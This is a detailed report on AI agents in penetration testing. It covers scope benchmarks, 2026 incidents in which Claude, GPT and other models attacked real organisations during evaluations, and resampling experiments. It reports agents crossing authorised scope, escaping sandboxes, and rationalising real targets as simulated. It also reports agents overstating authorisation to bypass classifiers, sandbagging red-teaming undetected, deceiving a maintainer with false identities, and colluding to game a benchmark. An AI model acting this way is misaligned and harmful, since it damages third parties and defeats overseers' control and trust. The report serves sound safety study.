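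Careful deception is harder to detect. In the proxied-target test, the agents inspected a real site and still called it a development environment. An intermediary can affect much of what an agent sees, so the agent would need evidence from outside the connection it was inspecting. The proposal doesn't explain where that evidence would come from.

Inspecting a target also means contacting it. Loading a public page is harmless, but a thorough survey of a server is the first stage of many attacks, and the owner may not have agreed to it. An agent should therefore ask about permission before it starts such a survey. Any rule that calls for inspection would need to limit how far the agent may go while it is still deciding whether to proceed.

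Even a perfect inspection of a system couldn't show whether its owner had agreed to a test. Refusing to test any real system would avoid this problem, but it would make an agent useless for penetration testing. Some of the models in the benchmark asked afterwards for documents proving permission, but these can be forged.

The benchmark gives little reason to think that today's agents would act on what they found. Most of the models looked at the target before going ahead, and most could identify a real site at its real address, but they did not refuse. Telling agents to look first would change little unless developers also trained them to treat what they find as a reason to stop. Since the benchmark, Anthropic has directly tested how its models respond to cues about authorisation.

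### Always refuse, always allow, or decide by context

Jones and colleagues also suggest sorting targets into three groups. Agents would always refuse to attack "red" targets, which for now means government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. They would always be willing to attack "green" ones, such as CTF servers and dummy sites on the user's own machine. Everything else would be "yellow", and the agent's decision would depend on context.

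The advantage of the red group is that the decision to refuse doesn't depend on the user's story. Under this rule, Claude should have refused to attack Mexico's tax authority however often the attacker repeated the bug-bounty story. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the rule would have covered the government agencies but not the companies.

An absolute rule would also block honest testers. The state judicial branch that authorised the Iowa courthouse test is part of government, and hospitals and power companies need testing at least as much as anyone else. These organisations would have to test without agents or use models that lack the rule. A red group makes more sense as the default for anonymous users than as a ban on everyone.

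The green group has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the agent correctly identifying its target. Every site in the benchmark's realistic tests belonged to a red sector, but when those sites appeared under local addresses, the models nearly always took them for development systems. An agent following the three-way rule would therefore have put a hospital or a government office in the group it may always attack.

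Jones and colleagues accept that most security work falls in the yellow group. For this work, their proposal changes little for the agent, which still can't be sure who owns the target or check the claim of authorisation. They present the categories as a starting point for discussion with policymakers, security professionals and AI developers, which seems fair.

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, would pay much less attention to what users say. Their framework scores the technical content of a request on five properties:

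- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the work takes
- how far it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it

A developer can then set a policy, such as allowing only requests with low risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit. Under such a policy, a false claim of permission doesn't help an attacker, and an honest defender doesn't need to phrase a request in a particular way. That would address much of the inconsistency in the Scale AI results.

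Ownership isn't one of the five properties, so a scan of the user's own server and a scan of a stranger's can score the same. Naming a hospital's power system, however, can raise a request's risk score. Linder and colleagues point out that their method judges each request on its own, so it can miss an attacker who splits the work into small tasks, as the GTG-1002 operators did. They recommend additional controls across requests and suggest giving verified users more access.

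Experts assigned these scores and sometimes disagreed. Their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request were especially subjective, because they had worked in different organisations. A working system would need to produce the scores automatically, and the paper leaves that problem open.

### Genuine permission with limits

An agent that has real permission still has to stay within it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models do so, most of them newer than those in the Gray Swan benchmark. In each of its 30 web-security tasks, a client asks for a particular finding, and the task is designed so that the agent can complete it only by breaking the client's rules. In one, an agent reviewing a helpdesk could read a restricted ticket only by changing who owned it, which the client had asked it not to do.

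The models' rates of crossing the stated boundary ranged from 13% of runs for Arcee's Trinity Large Thinking to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet but crossed it in 30% of runs, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less restrained. Trinity completed only 12% of the tasks when there were no restrictions, so in some runs it may have stayed within the boundary because it couldn't get that far.

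Of the 558 violations, 227 are certain because the agent submitted a flag it could only have got by breaking the rules. An AI judge found the other 331 by reading the agents' action records. In an audit, a human expert agreed with 36 of 50 violations the judge had reported and found none it had missed. Correcting for the judge's false reports lowers the violation rate to about 62% for Sonnet 4.6 and about 4% for Trinity, but the rate remains substantial for most of the models.

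In 46 runs an agent obtained the flag by a forbidden action and then did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a model realised it had gone out of scope and began looking for a permitted route. With a real client, the breach would already have happened by then.

Caldwell and colleagues wrote each scope both as a casual message and as a formal brief with rules of engagement. The formal wording did not consistently change the violation rate. Together with the Gray Swan results, this suggests that models more readily treat a scope as permission to begin than as a reason to stop, though the two benchmarks used different models and tasks.

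Real agents would probably break the rules less often than this, since most real jobs can be done without doing so. The tasks also looked rather like CTFs. A model that noticed this might have been more careful because it suspected a test, or less careful because it thought it was playing a game, and the benchmark can't separate these effects.

People working with an agent also struggle to stay within scope. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 40 penetration testers into 20 pairs matched by experience. One tester in each pair worked alone and the other used Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. After eight hours on identical practice networks, 15 of the 20 testers with an agent had gone outside the authorised scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without.

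The testers with an agent made 505 out-of-scope attempts, and the others made eight. Four people made 87% of the 505, so the typical tester with an agent made far fewer than the group's average. All 20 had told the agent the scope at the start. The agents were also useful, as testers who had one averaged 66 points for security findings, against 27 for people working alone.

Part of this difference has innocent explanations. An agent can try many more things in eight hours, so it has more chances to stray. The researchers also picked the model partly because it would help with authorised tests without frequent safety interruptions, and a stricter model might have behaved differently. But the agent working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts without getting into the internal network, so the human testers' deeper progress can't be the whole cause.

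Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience. Among those who mainly give an agent a goal and let it work, 43% said one of their most frequent problems was the agent straying from scope or safety limits. One respondent thought an agent could lose these limits partway through a job, when software shortens the record of a long session to save space.

### Newer models

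In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The model may have become more cautious in general without getting better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, though Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, although it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. It might therefore be better at respecting the limits set by someone with real permission, but easier to persuade with a false story.

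Claims of authorisation can also come from the agent itself. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

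Models still refuse some requests from defenders. Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless security work because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, though they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Security professionals quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, complain that even when the developer has vetted a user, a model may answer a request fully one day and refuse it the next.

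A benchmark that looks only for refusals would also count a run as cooperation when the model underperforms without saying so. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model had done this on legitimate red-teaming and other safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

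## What happened when exercises reached real systems?

In July 2026, AI developers and testers began disclosing incidents in which they had given agents hacking exercises and some of the agents had attacked organisations and people unconnected to the tests. Nobody had set out to deceive the models, argue with them or disguise the work, so the incidents show what an exercise framing can do by itself. They are a poor guide to how often the framing would work for a member of the public, because the models ran without the cyber classifiers and other safeguards that developers add before release.

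### A genuine exercise with an open connection

Anthropic has described four such incidents, all in CTF evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers the first three it found, identifies the partner as the AI security company Irregular.

Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had to retrieve a flag from another machine. The exercises did use made-up scenarios and purpose-built targets. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines had a live internet connection, and neither company knew.

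None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. A penetration tester would have had a written plan covering both. Once the connection was open, the models had no list to check an unfamiliar address against, and they had been given a false statement suggesting that any address they reached must belong to the exercise. A written plan may seem unnecessary for a sealed exercise, since there should be nothing else to reach.

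Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, but it had not removed the models' own safety training. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with a single instance of Claude working actively for 10 to 34 hours. No person stepped in during any of them.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.6

The oldest incident dates from January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end the session, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to end the session seven more times.

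In the meantime, the model looked for other ways to the flag and found a machine that belonged to an outside party. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read personal information about one person. Nothing it found led it to stop, and the session ended when it had used up all the text it was allowed to process.

This model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it was wrong about whose machine it had reached. It treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected to the exercise in only 1%. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and is less concerned about it, mainly because the model tried so often to quit. A working exit command would probably have prevented the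 incident.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a chat application run by a fictional company. It attacked the intended target for most of the session without success, then searched for anything else the company might own. It found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. The same thing happened in four separate runs.

Across the four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user account. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it then knew about.

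In all four runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real, but it carried on because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the names matched. When Anthropic later questioned it at different points in the session, it favoured the explanation that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. Nobody had told it this, so the model itself assumed the kind of permission that an attacker claiming authorisation would have to invent.

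It also found accounts that earlier visitors seemed to have created on the company's system, including one with "ctf" in its email address. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them. They may have come from other runs of the same test, but they suggest that a name chosen for a fictional company can repeatedly lead agents to a real one.

### Claude Mythos 5

The Mythos 5 incident reached the largest number of outside systems. The model tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this kind of solution, though it thinks that plausible, but the model published the package on the real PyPI.

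PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

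Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

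From then on, the agent treated new evidence as part of the exercise. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters. It spent most of the session trying to register the accounts it needed, and at one point tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an evaluation.

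Outsiders can check more of this incident than of most cases involving AI agents. Anthropic published a transcript of the run, which it did not do for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, also reports that a member of an online group that searches the web for traces of AI agents had independently identified the package.

### An unreleased research model

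The remaining incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The test system was set to shut down the model's assigned target after 24 hours, and did so while the model was still working on it. The model then reached the public internet while looking for the target.

The agent then tried to find out where it was. It ran tests and produced about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning about whether the internet was real, then decided that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It mistook machines near its old target for targets assigned to other contestants. Even if they had been, it would not have been authorised to attack them.

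The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, tried to break into several systems and succeeded with one. It downloaded files from that system and installed a way to control it remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack. It was the only model in the four incidents to stop because it concluded that its target was real. However, when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts.

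### Two searches for incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. After searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, Anthropic identified the Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research-model incidents on 24 July.

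Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and contacted the affected organisations. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April. An agent had entered a real organisation's systems using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the victim might never have learned of it without Anthropic's search.

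That search used AI agents to save time, and it missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and so discovered the January incident with Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

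Six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a reliable failure rate, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained outside access, whether or not it did. Without that access, it could not have attacked a stranger, however poor its judgement. The wider search also relied on Claude to interpret the transcripts, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated could mislead an AI monitor too.

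### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been given false information and had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. But it said Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

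The emphasis had shifted by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still said that the design of the evaluations had contributed, and it left open whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their environment was real.

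In September Anthropic settled on the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" to describe Claude's behaviour. It said its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they relied on Claude's own account of its beliefs. If a false story about testing simply misinforms a model, better information should correct the mistake. But if the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, the story only has to get it started, and later evidence may not stop it.

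The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model the command results from the incident, one at a time. They judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly whether each result looked real, while the 1% includes only remarks that the model volunteered, and in 27% of its actions it didn't address the question. But in the other 72% it described the results as part of a simulation, so its silence doesn't explain the whole difference. The research model showed a smaller gap while it was actively considering the question, reading 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh instance.

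Mythos 5 also became more confident that its actions would not affect real systems, even as evidence to the contrary grew. Anthropic paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers soon after committing to publish the package, but in close to zero by the time it published it.

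Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The company's tools for examining a model's internal activity gave weak signs of doubts that the model hadn't expressed, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive. The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on those results. Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company with real users and attacked it anyway, so believing it was in a simulation can't excuse the attack.

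Training may explain why an exercise framing worked so well on these models. Much of Claude's training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings in those episodes were simulated, but the model made the same assumption when it was on the real internet.

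Anthropic had also trained another version of Mythos 5 with exercises designed to teach it to respect boundaries, such as tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the version trained without these exercises because employees found that version much more usable and the two had scored similarly on alignment tests. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 less well behaved than later models. However, it found no single root cause, and the Opus 4.7 incident shows that the problem wasn't limited to Mythos 5.

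Containment remains just as important. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It has since asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their test systems by default, monitor runs as they happen and confirm beforehand that each task can be solved. Confirming that tasks can be solved matters because two of the four incidents began after the model lost its target, and a third began after it failed to find the flag.

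The partners must also state the scope in every prompt and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open by accident. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and may give a model a reason to think that the internet it can reach is fake.

### The British institute's incident

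According to its *Incident Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas Anthropic had opened the connection by accident. AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations.

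Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. The other two actions came from one of AISI's 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

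In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

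AISI noticed the activity much sooner than Anthropic had noticed its own incidents. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But this was general monitoring, and by then agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it will no longer grant internet access by default.

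No agent broke out of AISI's isolated environment, but the institute had restricted the agents too little. It had not told them to avoid using the internet against other people, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

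The exercise framing seems to have helped Mythos 5 justify its conduct, but not to explain that conduct fully. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its human targets were simulated. It also often attacked even when it would say, if asked, that real people would be harmed. In an accompanying article, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

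### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Failed containment played a larger part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had put its models in an isolated environment, but they escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that two models were involved. Many instances of them ran at once and worked together on the attack, on a far larger scale than in any of the other incidents.

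METR investigated the case on site at OpenAI for six days, without payment, and published its findings on 26 August. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

Accounts of the motive differ slightly. Willison (2026) writes that the attack was meant to get the solutions to the benchmark OpenAI was running. According to noze, METR's reconstruction is that the agents were trying to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Either motive looks more like cheating on a test than mistaking Hugging Face for a practice target. The exercise gave the agents a score to pursue, but nothing in either account suggests that they needed to believe Hugging Face was fake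 or had agreed to an attack.

METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so transcripts may be unreliable evidence of what an agent "believed". Anthropic relied heavily on transcripts to analyse its own incidents, although it reports no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in them.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models, too, entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. These cases show that the problem extends beyond one developer or testing partner. But a break-in during a test doesn't alone show whether the model thought the victim was part of an exercise, so these cases add little evidence about framing.

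### METR's review of the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident.

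A separate METR document from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's broader claims about risk using only the company's internal report from August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. The main public explanation of why Claude attacked real organisations therefore still comes from Anthropic, which trained Claude and has already revised its account once.

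## What makes an agent stop: signs that the target is real, or signs that access is forbidden?

Anthropic's account of its four incidents is based partly on experiments in which the company changed one detail of a recorded session and let the model continue. Telling an agent to keep away from a system usually worked better at stopping it than showing it evidence that the system was real. AISI has since run similar tests on Mythos 5 and OpenAI models, with broadly the same result.

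### Rerunning a recorded session

In a method called resampling, researchers cut off the record of an incident just before an agent's harmful action and have the model continue from there. This works because the model chooses each action based on the text in front of it, which is mostly the record of its session so far. The model's output varies, so researchers repeat this many times and count how often it takes the action. They then change one thing in the record, such as a line in a server's reply, and count again. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the change probably caused the difference.

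This is stronger evidence than asking a model afterwards why it attacked, as Jones and colleagues did. Anthropic also questioned its models, by pausing the record and adding a message from a person, but found that the answers changed with the wording.

In some reruns the company sampled only the next action. In longer ones, a second Claude model made up the servers' replies, so nothing reached a real system. Those replies may not be realistic. The model also starts partway through a session in which it has often already misbehaved, and it may continue partly because it sees that record. The resulting rates measure how a model behaves at a particular moment in an incident, which a fresh agent might rarely reach.

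Language models also graded the results, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. It is most confident about comparisons between versions of the same record, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both versions similarly.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of that session unchanged, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a more forceful prohibition in the operator's message reduced it to zero.

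| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login or scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of an established company | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Prohibition from the operator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version. If so, the notice reduced the number of reruns with more aggressive actions from ten to one. The operator's prohibition may not be quite as reliable as it looks, because zero out of 48 reruns is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

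The registration record was unlikely to make much difference, and Anthropic didn't expect it to. Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when asked. The comparison shows that more proof doesn't stop a model that already believes the company is real, but it doesn't test how such proof would affect a model that believes it is in a simulation.

Opus 4.7 raised the question of who owned the system, or whether it was allowed to be there, in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not have permission. In one exchange it put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, then acknowledged one question later that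 it should have stopped as soon as it reached a real site.

That second question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with people might have conceded the point whether or not it was true. But the concession was correct, and the model needed no new information to make it. Jones and colleagues similarly found that models identified real websites when asked but attacked them regardless. In both cases, the model could answer the relevant question when prompted but seldom addressed it while working.

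These results are less reassuring about attackers who pretend to be running a security test than about accidents. The operator in Anthropic's incident was honest and would gladly have forbidden the attack. An attacker with a false story writes the operator's message, and can claim to have the permission that Opus 4.7 only assumed. The target's owner can still post a notice forbidding access, but the reruns did not test whether a notice would stop the agent if the operator insisted that the owner had agreed.

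### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Mythos 5 gave a different excuse by repeatedly describing the internet as simulated. If it had simply been mistaken, evidence that the internet was real should have made it more careful. Anthropic tested this by adding such evidence, including details of genuine security certificates, at two points in the session. The first was when the model was still exploring what it could reach and had not harmed anyone, and the second was when it was about to commit to publishing its malicious package.

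In reruns from the later point, the evidence raised the share in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But Mythos 5 still went on to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, whether the researchers had added signs of reality, signs of a simulation or nothing. In reruns from the earlier point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89%, with no clear effect from the evidence.

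At the end of each rerun, the researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they might in 17% of cases after seeing signs that the target was real, compared with 10% when the record was unchanged and 3% after signs of a simulation. The error ranges are wide and overlap, so this result is much weaker than the change in what the model said about its target.

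When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. But in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

A good imitation can include a certificate, and Mythos 5 could explain away almost any other sign that the target was real in the same way. It could not explain away the plain statement like this. But real servers don't normally carry a notice that they are not replicas, so an agent in real use will mostly see the kind of evidence that failed to stop Mythos 5.

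AISI's experiments show the contrast between facts and prohibitions more clearly. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model from a summary of the session up to just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

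After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 clarifications in place, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs.

A prohibition stopped 22 of 25 runs, after 16 statements of fact had stopped none. Three failures is still a poor record for such a direct order. However, the order appeared in the agent's summary of its own work, and it might have been more effective in a message from the operator, where people would usually put it.

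### How quickly a scope reminder fades

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how far back in the record the message appeared. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of reruns. That fell to 55% with one turn in between, 45% with two and 40% with three.

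Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. But the experiment may exaggerate how quickly an instruction loses its effect. The turns after an earlier reminder seem likely to have come from the original recording. If so, the transcript made it look as if the model had already received the reminder and ignored it. In a live session, a model given the reminder would usually have stopped before those later turns.

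The result is more worrying for long sessions where the agent has stayed within scope for hours and then runs out of permitted options. By then the original instruction may be thousands of steps back. An operator could repeat the scope regularly, but one run in ten continued even when the reminder was the last thing the model had read.

One penetration tester surveyed by Yu and colleagues worried that when an agent's software replaces a long record with a summary, the summary could omit the agent's limits. The 2026 incidents suggest that summaries can also preserve a mistake. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the original summary in the AISI case described real people as "personas", and the researchers had to replace such words before they could run a fair test.

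A summary can also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 had almost stopped acknowledging that its actions might affect real systems. After the software summarised the session a second time, the share of answers acknowledging this rose to about 40%, although nothing about the target had changed.

The wording of the scope had a large effect on how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that AISI tested in simulations, behaved. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) studied supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or services the victim relies on. They gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed certain parts of the network as in scope. The internet was not on the list, but the instructions did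 not rule it out.

GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing. When Souly and colleagues added a line stating that anything not on the list was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. The line only closed a gap in the instructions that a model looking for a way to continue could read as permission. It gave no information about whether the outsiders were real.

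GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of its runs on these scenarios, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Human testers are supposed to do the same when they are unsure about scope. But nobody was there to reply, and the test software sent a standard message telling the agent to continue and use its judgement. In 44% of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated that message as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

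An agent that asks for confirmation but accepts any reply is not much harder to mislead than one that never asks, because a dishonest operator could say yes.

### A permitted way to give up

Anthropic's internal research model was somewhat more responsive than Mythos 5 to signs that the target was real. In the original run, it eventually stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake. Inserting a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real made it stop every time. Inserting a neutral statement raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the reasoning had some effect by itself.

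Evidence that a target was real did not make the model give up its task. In another set of reruns, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real while it was trying to work out where it was. The model interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked the real systems it had found, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching in this way may eventually mistake another real system for part of the exercise.

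The researchers got a better result when they changed the model's instructions to let it end the session without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. To do so, it had to use a command and give a valid justification. When they started from the point at which the model discovered that its original target was gone, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. When they started later, after the model had spent time debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns.

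This is probably the most practical result in the assessment, because it requires no judgement about whether a system is real or who owns it. It also fits the Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model attacked an outside party only after its command to quit had failed. The timing suggests that an exit works best before the model starts to justify continuing.

Anthropic does not report how often the model would use such an exit to abandon a task it could still solve. An exit would also do little to stop someone who deliberately points an agent at a working system, because the task would be possible and the agent would have no reason to use it.

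### Honest error or reasoning bent towards the task

An agent that attacks a real system while calling it simulated may have made an honest mistake based on what it had been told. Or its reasoning may have favoured whichever conclusion let it finish the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning and Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Both terms can apply even if the model does not know it is misleading anyone.

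The false statement about internet access and the models' training in simulations are good reasons to think they made an honest mistake. Some of the evidence was also confusing. For example, the research model found that a well-known public storage site was missing and that some replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed the period when the model weighed this evidence, it concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so its original mistake was not a fluke.

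Fresh instances of Mythos 5 recognised far more of the command results as real than the model had during the incident, but they saw each result by itself and had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. Even a reasonable agent that trusted its instructions would interpret ambiguous results differently after reading that statement, so it may explain some of the gap.

Mythos 5's answers under questioning are harder to explain as honest error. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%, although it had learned nothing relevant in between.

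The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. The difference is modest, but the evidence about the target was the same in both cases.

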